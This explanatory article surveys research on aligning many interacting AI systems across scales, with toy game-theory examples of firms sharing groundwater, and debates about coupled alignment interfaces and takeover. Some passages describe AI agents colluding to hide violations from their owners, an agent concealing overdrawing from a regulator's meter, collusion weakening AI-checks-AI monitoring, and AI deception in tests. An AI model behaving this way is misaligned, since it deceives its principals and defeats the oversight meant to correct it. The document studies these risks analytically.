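# Alignment between interacting learning systems at several scales

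## What alignment at several scales means and where the idea came from

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend them to pursue. Most alignment research studies one AI system and the one person or organisation it works for. Alignment at several scales is a small research direction that studies many AI systems acting at the same time on behalf of different people. Each system keeps learning from what the others do. Groups of these systems, along with the people they work with, make up teams, companies and markets whose behaviour can be hard to infer from their members. Researchers ask how the goals of systems at the same level can fit together, and how a group's goals can fit with those of its members.

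### Terms and an example

*Single-agent value alignment* is the problem of making one AI system pursue the goals or values of the person or group it serves. That person or group is the system's *principal*, a term from law and economics. An *agent* is a system that acts towards goals. A *learner* is a system whose behaviour changes with experience, during training, evolution or a conversation.

In an invented example, two firms grow vegetables on neighbouring land and pump water from the same underground supply. Each firm runs a team of AI agents. One forecasts the weather, another decides how much to pump, and a third sells the crop.

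A *level*, or scale, is a layer of organisation at which one can describe a system. This case has five, from lowest to highest: the drives within a single agent, the agent as a whole, the team, the firm with its human staff, and the market in which both firms sell. As an example of the lowest level, the pumping agent may have learned in training both to follow the firm's instructions and to push up the yield figures, and these habits conflict in a dry week. Where to stop is a matter of choice, and one could add the state that regulates pumping.

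Relations between agents at the same level, such as two firms or the forecasting and pumping agents in one team, are *horizontal*. Relations between a composite agent and its parts, such as a firm and its staff or a team and its agents, are *vertical*. The composite is the *superagent* and each part is a *subagent*. These labels are relative, since a team is a superagent to its members and a subagent of the firm. Influence in a vertical relation can run both ways. Staff shape what a firm does, and a firm may work to make its staff more loyal.

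The term *alignment interface* comes from the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, an academic team in Prague. It means the boundary between two systems with different goals, and a separate alignment problem arises at each one. Single-agent value alignment deals with one such interface, like that between the pumping agent and its firm. The case also has interfaces between the two firms, between a team and the firm that runs it, and between both firms and the villagers whose wells reach the same water. The Prague group objected that existing work usually picked one interface and ignored the rest of the world, which is safe only if the problems at different interfaces hardly affect one another.

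### The payoffs of the shared supply

Each season, each firm either restrains its pumping or overdraws. The numbers below are each firm's profit for the season, in arbitrary units.

| | Firm B restrains | Firm B overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restrains** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Firm A overdraws** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Take firm A's side first. If B restrains, A earns 3 by overdrawing and 2 by restraining. If B overdraws, A earns 1 by overdrawing and 0 by restraining. Overdrawing is worth one unit more either way, and the same sums hold for B. So both overdraw and each ends up with 1, although each could have had 2. This is a *social dilemma*: a situation in which each party does best by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off when all do. (With two players and payoffs in this order, it is the well-known prisoner's dilemma.)

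In game theory, mutual overdrawing is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. A firm that switched to restraint alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either firm could go from 2 to 3 by overdrawing. The outcomes where only one firm restrains are not equilibria either, because that firm gets 0 and could get 1 by overdrawing. The only equilibrium is therefore the outcome with the lowest total profit, which is 2, compared with 4 when both firms restrain and 3 when only one does. This can happen even if every AI agent involved serves its own firm faithfully.

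A table like this simplifies the situation in two important ways. First, it shows a single season between parties with fixed habits, whereas learners adapt. If firm B's agents pump less after a season in which firm A's agents held back, A's agents can learn that their restraint changes B's later behaviour, and the calculation above no longer holds. Second, the table treats each firm as a single decision-maker. The decision to overdraw might come from the owners, from bargaining within the team, or from one pumping agent's drive to increase yield. These cases would call for different remedies, but the table shows the same payoffs for all three.

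### Where the idea came from

Much early thinking about advanced AI imagined one very capable system that behaves like an ideal rational agent, acting to maximise a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a numerical score. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Drexler (2019) proposed a different model called "comprehensive AI services". In this model, general intelligence belongs to a growing collection of services that perform tasks, including developing new services. Agents are one kind of product among others. Drexler argued that such a collection is not equivalent to a single utility maximiser, and that even a system built entirely from rational agents need not maximise any utility function. He thought more study was needed of the conditions under which a system of services would avoid starting to behave like an agent.

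A year later Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave the field a vocabulary for counting the parties. They were writing about how AI could lead to human extinction, and they described the relation between people and AI systems as delegation. Their division has four kinds, with the number of humans always first:

- Single/single: one firm hands a task to one AI agent.
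- Single/multi: one firm hands its work to a team of agents.
- Multi/single: both firms appoint one agent to ration the water between them.
- Multi/multi: each firm runs its own team, as in the shared-supply case.

Most earlier technical safety research had dealt with single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger thought that success there would soon lead to situations with several humans and several AIs, a claim they called the multiplicity thesis. Once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want to own or share control of it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also sell copies, and rival groups who see what the system can do will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger thought it wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world needs the answers, though they did not predict that people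 would fail to manage such situations.

Critch and Krueger's scheme is based on the number of humans and AI systems, and they noticed that it isn't always clear what should count as one. They allowed an institution to count as one human stakeholder if it is so well organised internally that an AI system can model it as one person. They left the question of when that condition holds open for research. They also pointed out that the same set of interacting AI systems may be seen as many systems or as one composite system, and that both views can be useful.

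The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague put them at the centre of its work. Jan Kulveit founded the group at Charles University after leaving the Future of Humanity Institute, which had published Drexler's report. The group's 2022 announcement named Drexler's services and the multi/multi programme as closely related work. The group began with three projects.

*Hierarchical agency* is the study of agents made of other agents. Game theory has extensive mathematics for horizontal relations, such as cooperation, threats and defection between two firms. The group saw nothing as good for vertical relations, between an agent and the agents that make it up, and wanted, in effect, a vertical game theory. Its announcement gives the example of a movement that turns its followers into cultists. The movement, as the superagent, gains agency while the people in it lose some of theirs.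 This is hard to express as an equation, though easy to describe in English.

Another project concerned *self-unaligned principals*. Alignment proposals tend to assume that a person has consistent preferences, but the group's toy model describes a person as several parts with different wants, a shared picture of the world, and a rule for combining the wants, such as voting. Aligning an AI with this person could mean serving whichever want wins the current vote or giving every part some weight, and an AI that does well by one reading may do badly by the other. Even a successfully aligned AI might pressure the person to become more consistent, because that could make its job easier.

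Kulveit later gave a real example in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), a conversation with Daniel Filan. An early Microsoft chatbot, whose underlying model was code-named "Sydney", told a New York Times journalist that his marriage was empty and that he should leave his wife. Most people took this as blatant misalignment. Kulveit did not dispute that, but observed that the journalist may well have wanted a juicy interview, and did get a famous article out of it, while Microsoft's public relations department presumably wanted something else. If a system receives conflicting wishes and no way to resolve them, almost anything it does will be aligned with something. This is a fair point about how loose the word "aligned" becomes when there is more than one wish to serve, but it is weak evidence about what went on inside Sydney, since the same reading would fit nearly any behaviour.

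The remaining project, *ecosystems of AI services*, drew directly on Drexler's picture of many systems that differ in power and specialisation, with none strong enough to take over the rest. The group worried that patterns nobody designed might start to behave in such ecosystems as though they had goals of their own.

By late 2024 Kulveit felt that these ideas had drifted too far from what most AI safety researchers were used to, and several attempts at a proper introduction had remained drafts. Kulveit therefore explained the subject to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and published the lightly edited transcript as *Hierarchical Agency* (2024). Before game theory, people knew a good deal about conflict and cooperation from war, gambling and board games, but few suspected that one body of mathematics could cover it all. Kulveit thinks that knowledge about agents within agents is in a similar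 state today, scattered over politics, biology and the study of firms. The dialogue also applies the idea to a single AI system, where training might leave one part that tracks helpfulness to the user and another that tracks harmlessness, with the behaviour of the whole depending on how they interact.

One reader asked if the key question was still whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy are aligned. Kulveit replied that "top" in this sense has nothing to do with power, since a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent with respect to its members but has little power. This clarifies the term but probably does less to address the reader's worry, because in many of the hierarchies that matter for safety, somebody does hold most of the power.

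Two more programmes followed in 2025. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo set out to develop a scale-free theory of agency, which would describe agents at every level with the same kind of mathematical object. In *Align to flourish*, the San Francisco start-up Softmax presented a plan to train simulated agents that learn to share the goal of their group's flourishing. The company calls this organic alignment. Softmax began with about ten people under Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin.

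### An unsettled name and a small field

This idea has no settled name. Forum readers of Kulveit's dialogue suggested "hierarchical agency", "multi-scale alignment" and "compositional agency", though one of them doubted that the first was the true name. The word "hierarchical" is also used in two senses. Kulveit uses it to mean that agents contain other agents. Softmax uses "hierarchical alignment" to mean control from above by rules or by a person in charge, which is the approach the company was founded to replace. Readers could easily conclude that Kulveit and Softmax are opponents, when they are working on much the same question.

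The best available head count comes from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which filed the work under yet another label, "Aligning what?". That heading covers everything from drives within one AI to institutions, markets and cultures. The review estimated that the equivalent of 5 to 10 people work on it full time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put all of technical AI safety at about 600 people, so this area has roughly one in a hundred of the field's researchers. When Kulveit described the Prague group to Filan in 2024, it consisted of Kulveit and four collaborators.

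The figure is larger if one includes related agendas. Arb Research grouped "Aligning what?" with five other agendas that start from many agents instead of one: theory for aligning multiple AIs (10 people), practical tools for the same purpose (10 to 15), aligning AI to its role in human practices and institutions (5), aligning it to a social contract (5 to 10), and taking account of the plurality of human values (5 to 15). The six total between 40 and 65 people. These numbers are rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and some people are probably counted more than once, as Kulveit, Ngo, Critch and Softmax all appear under more than one agenda.

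No newer count seems to exist, and related work has grown since. In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA. The announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), describes multi-agent safety as "a new area of research" and notes that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation. One of the call's four priorities is the behaviour of agent populations. On that topic, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* asks for formal definitions of a "collective agent", a group with coherent goals or abilities that one could not predict from its members. It says that existing definitions either need infeasibly many observations or rest on abstractions that are hard to apply in practice. This is very close to the problem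 that the Prague group raised in 2022, but most people would classify it as cooperative AI, so a head count based on labels could easily miss it.

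## Whether aligning each AI system separately is enough

Researchers in this small field share an assumption: success at single-agent value alignment would still leave a large problem unsolved. Suppose that developers could make every AI system serve its principal faithfully. The case that people might still get outcomes they cannot accept has four premises:

- Agents that are faithful to different principals carry their principals' conflicts into their dealings with each other.
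- What a group of agents brings about depends on the rules and pattern of their interaction as well as on their goals.
- Groups can act as agents themselves and put pressure on their members.
- The problems at different alignment interfaces affect one another, so nobody can solve them one at a time.

One clear case of conflict is enough to show that aligning each AI system separately does not guarantee a good outcome. The claim about interfaces matters more in practice, because if it were false, people could align the AI systems first and deal with everything else later.

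### Faithful agents with conflicting principals

In the shared-supply case, pumping agents that pursue only their own firm's profit, without error, will both overdraw. Each firm ends up with 1 instead of 2, even though each agent is aligned with its own firm.

Less faithful agents would do better. Suppose firm A's agent shows restraint by mistake in a share *a* of seasons and firm B's agent does so in a share *b*, independently of each other. Firm A's average profit is then 1 + 2*b* − *a*, because each lapse by its own agent lowers its profit by one unit and each lapse by B's agent raises it by two. If both agents lapse in a tenth of seasons, each firm averages 1.1. If firm A then repairs its agent, its average rises to 1.2 and firm B's falls to 0.9. If firm B also repairs its agent, both averages return to 1.

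The firms had this conflict before they bought any AI agents, and human managers would have overdrawn too. The example therefore shows only that faithful agents can leave a conflict in place, not that they make conflicts worse. Owners who prefer 2 to 1 would want their agents to negotiate a binding agreement, and capable agents may be better at this than managers. But somebody has to enforce the agreement, because otherwise each agent serves its firm best by signing and then overdrawing.

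The dilemma disappears if every AI serves the same common good. If both agents maximise the total profit of the two firms, each adds one unit to that total by showing restraint, whatever the other does. This is a good but limited answer to the premise.

But agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. Suppose the two agents can meter the water by an old method or a new one, and either method works only if both agents use it. The numbers are total profit, which both agents want to maximise.

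| | B's agent uses the old method | B's agent uses the new method |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent uses the old method** | 2 | 0 |
| **A's agent uses the new method** | 0 | 4 |

If each agent expects the other to keep using the old method, neither gains by switching alone, so both using the old method is a Nash equilibrium, although it yields half of what they would get if both switched. If *q* is the chance that the other agent switches, switching is worth it only when 4*q* is greater than 2(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above one third.

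Two agents that can talk would coordinate easily. Coordination is harder when there are thousands of agents or no time to talk, and sometimes because the agents are too alike. For example, two agents might each control a pump when exactly one pump has to run, because the pipe bursts if both do and runs dry if neither does. If the agents are copies of the same model with the same information, they will both start their pumps or both leave them off. If they can't communicate or tell their roles apart, the best they can do is toss a coin each, which works half the time.

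It is also unclear how the common good would be defined, since principals who disagree about the division of water will probably disagree about what is good for everyone. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents for a humanitarian charity, two national governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid after an earthquake, negotiating over airspace, routes and supplies under time pressure. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep its costs down and honour its contracts.

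### Rules and patterns of interaction

The same agents with the same goals can produce a different result under different rules. Suppose a regulator fines any firm that overdraws 2. If its neighbour restrains, a firm now earns 1 by overdrawing and 2 by restraining. If its neighbour overdraws, the firm earns −1 by overdrawing and 0 by restraining. Restraining earns more in both cases, so both firms restrain and get 2 each. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect.

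Carichon and colleagues argue more broadly that alignment is a dynamic and social process, so an agent that was aligned on its own may not stay aligned in a group. They start from the fact that research on multi-agent systems now has its own meaning for "alignment", which is that the agents' individual objectives fit a collective one.

The paper therefore separates *objective alignment* (the agents can do their task together), *human value alignment* (they respect basic values, such as protecting life) and *preferential alignment* (each agent serves its own user's preferences and understanding of those values). Agents can have one kind of alignment without another. For example, the earthquake agents might agree on a delivery plan quickly by adopting the priorities of the more powerful government, at the expense of the people in greatest need.

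Carichon and colleagues propose a standard that covers all three, called *holistic alignment*. An agent meets it if its objectives fit those of other agents well enough to get the task done, without compromising the balance and plurality of users' preferences and values, and while ensuring humanity's well-being. They accept that there may be no ideal solution and suggest looking among Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. This rules out waste but does little to ensure fairness. If there are a hundred medical kits and every party wants more of them, any division that uses all hundred is Pareto-optimal, including one that sends them all to a single country. They call for metrics to choose among such outcomes but do not supply them.

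Most of the support comes from research on human groups. People rely too much on confident members and check a leader's claims less than they should. Discussion can push a group towards more extreme views, and people feel less responsible for shared decisions. Where winners take nearly everything, sabotage and cheating become more common. Several of these effects appear even among people who share a goal, so if AI agents behaved the same way, serving a common good would protect them less than the payoffs above suggest.

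That "if" is important because Carichon and colleagues ran no experiments. Their clearest evidence about AI is a 2024 experiment on collusion, which is cooperation among agents that harms their principals or outsiders. In that experiment, by Fish and colleagues, pricing agents built on language models set prices above the competitive level. Carichon and colleagues call new risks inevitable in the main text. Their appendix reflects the evidence better, because there they write that mechanisms known from human behaviour may not transfer to AI agents and that readers should treat them as hypotheses to test.

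Their assumption that misalignment in a group requires members who differ in personality, values or ability also looks too strong. They list ways in which AI agents can differ, but the two agents at the pumps fail because they are identical, and people often run many copies of one model.

Carichon and colleagues mostly propose changing the setting rather than the agents. Groups could give every member's information equal weight, bring in outside judges of competence, let agents build reputations, and narrow the gap between what winners and losers receive. They also ask for rules that make responsibility traceable, and for test environments designed to reveal misalignment in groups, since in their view existing environments mainly measured cooperation, competition or success at tasks. Other researchers have since begun to meet this need with experiments on groups of language models.

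Someone who accepts that rules matter could still propose that developers make each AI faithful while lawmakers and regulators look after the rules, as they already do for people and firms. This division of labour would work if neither job interfered much with the other.

### Groups that put pressure on their members

Suppose firm A keeps several pumping agents, and after each season it drops the least profitable one and copies the best. The firm will soon drop an agent that pumps less to protect the villagers' wells, even if nobody there decided to ignore the villagers. A developer who checked each agent at delivery would find nothing wrong, because the change comes later, from which agents the firm keeps.

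The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group cares about such composite agents partly because firms, states and movements already often have more power than any individual person. The group expects this to continue if AI advances gradually, even as machines replace the people in them. Two composite agents may also compete for the same members, as when a team and its company both want an employee's loyalty. An AI agent that works for a department could face similar competing demands, which would make "faithful to its principal" ambiguous.

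The example can be described purely in terms of incentives and selection, without calling the firm an agent, and the developer's problem stays the same. So the case against aligning each system separately requires only the pressure from incentives and selection. Calling the group an agent is justified only if it improves predictions, and whether it does depends on how one tests for group agency.

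The Prague group's complaint that vertical relations lack a good theory also drew an objection from a commenter on the announcement, who pointed out that organisational economics has a lot of game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors. The commenter thought some of it would carry over, but added that these fields also have big unsolved problems and that simple solutions have been hard to find.

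Another commenter questioned where a single system ends. People usually treat a three-layer neural network as one agent, but one could also call each layer an agent that passes messages to the next, and the training would be the same. The commenter imagined training that rewards manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. If each layer specialised in one of these tasks, and training adjusted it only for that task, the layers would end up with different values and the network's behaviour would be a compromise among them. The commenter said that real networks are nowhere near so neatly divided. But if even a weak version of this holds, aligning one system already involves several parties.

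One objection is that only the agents at the top of a hierarchy need aligning. This has some force if "top" means the most powerful, though Kulveit uses the word differently. If one agent controlled all the others, aligning it might well be enough, since it could settle conflicts among the rest, set the rules and correct any group that drifted. The objection fails where power is spread out, as in the shared-supply case, where each firm controls its own agents and neither controls the other firm or the market.

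### Whether the interfaces can be handled one at a time

The division of labour between developers and lawmakers assumes that the problems at different alignment interfaces are separate, or *uncoupled*. The Prague group's typical example of work that relies on this assumption is trying to align the first powerful AI with its creators and expecting it to then handle politics and the other alignment problems well. The group put significant probability on the problems interacting strongly, and named two cases in which it would expect this.

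*Truthful AI* proposes developing and governing AI systems that do not lie. In the shared supply example, this could affect several interfaces. If the firms' agents could not lie, each firm could trust what the other's agent said about its plans, and the regulator could trust both agents' reports. However, each firm would have an agent that refuses some of the firm's orders, and whoever decided which statements count as lies would have considerable power.

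The other case was a narrow AI that is good at modelling and persuading people. The group expected its alignment to interact strongly with politics and geopolitics. For example, if such a system served a political campaign perfectly, it could change who governs, and therefore which rules the developers of the next system must follow.

Success at one interface can also undo success at another. Suppose the regulator detects overdrawing half the time and charges a fine of 4. The expected fine is 2, so neither firm overdraws. Firm A then buys an agent that serves it better, partly by keeping overdrawing out of the meter readings. The regulator now catches A one time in ten. The expected fine falls to 0.4, less than the 1 that A gains by overdrawing, so it no longer deters A.

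Perhaps a properly aligned agent would not deceive a regulator, but honesty toward regulators is a requirement beyond serving the principal, and the firm may not want to pay for it. Developers or lawmakers would have to impose it, which would mean considering both interfaces together.

Such examples show that coupling can happen. It is still an empirical question how strong coupling usually is, and the Prague group offered a judgement of probability without a measurement. Problems can sometimes be taken in order despite coupling. If one interface is far more dangerous than the rest, it makes sense to put most of the effort there, even if the others will need attention later.

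### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, raised this kind of objection in the comments on the 2022 announcement. He wrote that the interface between AI developers and one AI is hugely more difficult and lethal than every other interface, and different in kind. He acknowledged that an AI company has a terrible security problem if one employee can sell its code to China, and that governments do not understand what is going on. But he thought that solving these problems takes skills that have almost nothing to do with building a very capable AI that does not kill people, and that nobody had a reasonable plan for building one.

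Yudkowsky also suggested that the group took this approach because the technical problem looks hopeless, so people move to problems that look easier and then draw a neat diagram implying that the two are related. Yudkowsky did not object to work on AI governance that could leave the world better placed to use a technical breakthrough if one came, provided that the people doing it admitted that it could not succeed without one.

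Kulveit addressed what seemed to be the underlying disagreement instead of answering point by point. Kulveit understood Yudkowsky to picture a sharp boundary between weak systems, which are safe but can't help with alignment, and strong systems, which could help but will kill everyone by default. Kulveit expected mostly gradual change, with useful systems in between. With good enough oversight, developers could notice that they were nearing danger and slow down. Kulveit also expected politics to have become strange by then, making plans that assume today's politics a poor guide.

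They also differed on how things could end well. As Kulveit understood it, in Yudkowsky's best case the leading team builds an aligned AI that gains a decisive advantage and stops all other teams. Kulveit called this implausible and dangerous, arguing that if progress is gradual, the most powerful AI will still be much weaker than the rest of the world, which will resist a takeover. People would then have to align a whole ecosystem of systems, and perhaps coordinate it so that no unbounded superintelligence forms. Kulveit thought good mathematics would help with this, much as the mathematics of nuclear deterrence helped the world avoid nuclear war. Kulveit conceded that someone who held the sharper view should be far more pessimistic about humanity's prospects and about the group's work.

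A third participant, who defended the group's approach, said that the idea of interfaces did not mainly point to governance research and that the labels in the announcement's diagram may have misled people. This participant objected to studying developers and one AI in isolation because nobody really knows what the goal of alignment is, and the usual idea of success is informal and close to "not losing right away". For instance, human preferences might change through steps that people endorse each time, yet end somewhere that people today would find repugnant, and it is unclear whether that would count as success. A wider view adds problems, but it may also clarify what people want. This is a good point, though it would do little to persuade Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die before the question comes up.

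Other commenters doubted that gradual progress was the real point of disagreement. One wrote that Kulveit had put three separate claims under one label:

- Models that behave very differently are far apart in the space of possible models.
- The final stretch of AI progress will be slow.
- Developers can build models that are too weak to threaten humanity's existence but able to help enough with alignment.

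The commenter saw no reason why these should all be true or all be false together. Another commenter had reacted to the announcement much as Yudkowsky did, but did not think the disagreement depended on gradual progress or on how strange the world would become. Kulveit replied with a chain of questions that might connect the two. Will organisations move important parts of their thinking to AI? Will AI systems do much of the alignment work inside companies such as OpenAI? Does it matter to the technical problem whether 300 or 30,000 people work on it?

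Kulveit gave a fuller account of the gradual view in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). If capabilities grow without true jumps, some systems will try to deceive people and do it badly. Developers can keep testing for deception during training, and they will probably get more than one attempt at alignment. But gradual progress does not solve the problem. Kulveit could easily imagine near-perfect alignment of single human-level systems in a world where people end up powerless and have no idea what is going on. Researchers have since studied this possibility under the name "gradual disempowerment".

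One reader of *Continuity Assumptions* replied that the order of events matters more than their smoothness. At some point an AI becomes able to kill everyone, and at some point people with AI help become able to prevent this. If the danger comes first, smooth progress is not very reassuring. Kulveit proposed aiming for a world in which no single AI can ever kill everyone. This was already true in 2022, and people could try to keep it true. The reader thought this might not be realistic, because people would need working defences against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, manipulation into nuclear war and much else. They would also have to build these defences within the law and with AI systems they did not fully trust, while a rogue AI would face no such limits.

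The readers' criticism seems right and suggests a better way to divide the two camps. Separate alignment could be enough if one system ends up in charge, serves its creators faithfully and governs well. The case against it assumes that several systems or organisations can resist one another. Gradual progress makes that more likely but does not guarantee it, because a steady lead can still grow into a decisive one. Even if Yudkowsky is right that the interface between developers and one AI is by far the hardest, success there would not resolve a conflict between two firms whose AI systems both work as intended.

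### How the dispute looks in 2026

Several of Kulveit's expectations have held up. General AI systems now do valuable research, including on alignment, but are not strong enough to overpower humanity. Researchers have caught some of them deceiving people in tests. Several companies have models of roughly similar strength, so conflicts between principals are a practical concern. AI has also become a subject of elections and diplomacy, which counts against Yudkowsky's 2022 view that the relevant ideas were outside what governments could discuss. However, governments can discuss a danger for years without controlling it.

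These facts are weaker evidence against a sudden jump than they may seem. A reader of *Continuity Assumptions* pointed out that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares always expected some measures of progress to look smooth in hindsight. They did not expect these to be the measures with the most practical impact, or think anyone could identify the smooth ones beforehand. So a jump could still come, and alignment methods that work on today's models might fail after it. Nothing that has happened by 2026 refutes the view of another reader, who expected a fairly quick final stretch and thought that even a year or two would make little difference, because the remaining safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause.

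The claim that different interfaces require unrelated skills is easier to test now than it was in 2022. Yudkowsky's examples were about relations between people, such as disloyal staff and ignorant governments, where the claim is plausible. The exchange barely covered interfaces between AI systems. Companies now run teams of AI agents, so researchers can check whether training that makes a model honest with its user also makes it honest with the other agents.

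## How alignment differs from cooperation and how each is measured

Alignment in the single-agent sense is a relation between an agent and its principal, while cooperation is a relation between agents that act together so that each achieves more of its goals. Either can occur without the other. If training makes AI agents more honest and helpful towards each other, whether that is good depends on whom the agents serve.

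### Four cases at the shared supply

If faithful pumping agents cannot make a binding agreement, both overdraw and each firm earns 1. If they can, both limit their pumping and each firm earns 2.

Now suppose training has left each agent with a drive to pump as much as possible and no concern for profit. The owners can't check the pumps themselves, so they reward each agent for reporting the other when it overdraws. On the agents' own scale, overdrawing is worth 1 if nobody reports it and −1 if somebody does. Restraint is worth 0, and a correct report adds 0.5.

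Agents that look out only for themselves will report each other, because they are rewarded for reporting. An agent that overdraws then loses 1, so neither overdraws and each firm earns 2. If the agents instead agree not to report each other, both overdraw and get 1 instead of 0, while each firm's profit falls from 2 to 1.

| | Agents cooperate | Agents do not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful agents** | Both restrain; each firm earns 2 | Both overdraw; each firm earns 1 |
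| **Unfaithful agents** | Both overdraw and keep quiet; each firm earns 1 | Each would report the other, so both restrain; each firm earns 2 |

Cooperation between the agents helps the firms if the agents are faithful and hurts the firms by the same amount if they are unfaithful. The pact of silence is a social dilemma for the agents, since an agent that breaks it gets a payoff of 1.5. So the same skills that let faithful agents keep a promise to save water would let unfaithful agents keep a promise to deceive their owners.

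The pact is a form of collusion that harms the agents' own principals. Faithful agents can collude too. If the firms' selling agents agree to raise the price of vegetables, both firms gain at their customers' expense. Conflict between unfaithful agents does not always protect the firms. If the owners replaced the bonus for reports with a prize for the highest yield, each agent might damage the other's pump.

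Collusion is a practical problem for AI safety because several proposals for safer AI rely on one system to check another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion in such schemes among its implications. These schemes need agents that do not collude, even if people want them to cooperate in most other ways.

### What cooperation research studies

Cooperative AI became a named research programme in 2020, when Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues defined it in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Much AI research had aimed to make single agents more intelligent, and they wanted more work on groups' ability to solve problems. They asked for a precise scope, partly to keep the term distinct from "aligned AI" and "beneficial AI".

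Dafoe and colleagues name four things that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and having institutions such as norms or legal systems. In one of their examples, a car is trying to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may be willing to make room, but only if the car can commit to moving on instead of staying in that driver's lane. Countries face the same problem when they promise to share medical supplies and then come under great pressure to break the promise in a pandemic.

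Skill at cooperating can also be dangerous. A group can use it to exclude others, and some of the abilities that make cooperation possible are similar to those that make coercion possible. For example, an agent that can commit to keeping a promise can probably also commit to carrying out a threat.

A 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation classifies failures by the agents' goals and by what people want from the agents. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and *conflict* is such a failure among agents with different goals. *Collusion* is cooperation where people do not want it, as in a market that depends on competition. The report also lists seven risk factors, including private information, selection pressures and the difficulty of making credible commitments.

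Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, are more concerned with why cooperation appears in some groups and not in others. They compare two research traditions. Complex systems science usually studies many simple agents for which "cooperate" is a ready-made option, and tries to work out the conditions under which it spreads. Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from rewards in richer environments, where they first have to discover what cooperating would consist of. Work in this tradition tends to improve cooperation first and explain it later, and its simulations are expensive and hard to interpret. Barfuss and colleagues want to combine the two by describing learning itself with equations simple enough to analyse. (Particular learning algorithms that produce cooperation are a large subject of their own.)

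Cooperation research has much in common with multi-scale alignment. Both fields study social dilemmas, and Hammond and colleagues also expect conflict between agents that serve their principals well. The fields also share people, such as Kulveit, who contributed to Hammond and colleagues' report. Cooperation research also covers every scale, from two drivers to international politics, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that biologists describe the history of life as the formation of ever larger cooperative structures.

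Multi-scale alignment mainly adds an interest in vertical relations and in goals that change. Dafoe and colleagues say that the problem of improving joint welfare is relatively well defined for any given situation and set of agents. That seems right once somebody has settled who the agents are and what is good for them. But suppose a firm trains its staff until they want nothing except the firm's success. They will cooperate better and be better off by their new wants, but they may be much worse off by their old ones. A researcher who takes the staff's present goals as given would count this as a success, while the Prague group, in its work on superagents, tries to explain the change.

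The boundary between alignment and cooperation is not sharp. Hammond and colleagues list "emergent agency" as a risk factor, in which harmless systems combine into something with different goals or abilities, and Barfuss and colleagues look for ways to achieve cooperation "across scales of organization". Still, most of the field's mathematics and the attempts to measure alignment and cooperation start with a fixed list of players and payoffs.

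### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) represents alignment and cooperation in one model. A *delegation game* has several principals with one agent each, and only the agents act. Each outcome has separate payoffs for the principals and the agents, because an agent's goals may differ from its principal's.

Their example has two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beachfront, but if both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they split up, they would average 4. This is a problem of *cooperation*. There is also a problem of *control* if a passenger would have preferred the sea view. Either problem can come from the agents' preferences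 or from a lack of skill, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment*: how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.
- *Individual capability*: how close an agent comes to its best possible reply to what the others are doing.
- *Collective alignment*: how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total welfare. Agents with stronger preferences count for more.
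- *Collective capability*: how much of the distance between the worst equilibrium and the best possible total the agents manage to cover by working together.

To compare preferences, one first has to put them on a common scale. In the version that Sourbut and colleagues use for their experiments, one lists an agent's payoffs in all outcomes, subtracts their average, and divides by the square root of the sum of the squares. Firm A's profits in the four outcomes of the shared-supply case are 2, 0, 3 and 1, which become 0.22, −0.67, 0.67 and −0.22. Individual alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the principal's list and the agent's. These are the results for three kinds of agent that firm A might use:

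| What the agent wants | Individual alignment with firm A | Firm A's profit if both firms use such an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The highest profit for its own firm | 1.00 | 1 |
| To overdraw, whatever the profit | 0.47 | 1 |
| The highest total profit for both firms | 0.42 | 2 |

The agent that only wants to overdraw behaves exactly like the faithful one here, though its individual alignment score is less than half as high. The agent with the lowest score produces the best result for the firm, provided the neighbour also uses such an agent. So individual alignment measures the similarity of preferences, as intended, but it is a poor guide to how well a principal will do among other principals.

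With two faithful agents, individual alignment and capability are both 1. Collective alignment is 0.05, hardly above the 0 of a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Collective capability is 0 because the agents end up at the game's only equilibrium. If an agreement to limit withdrawals held in half the seasons and both agents overdrew in the rest, the average profit would be 1.5 and collective capability would be 0.5.

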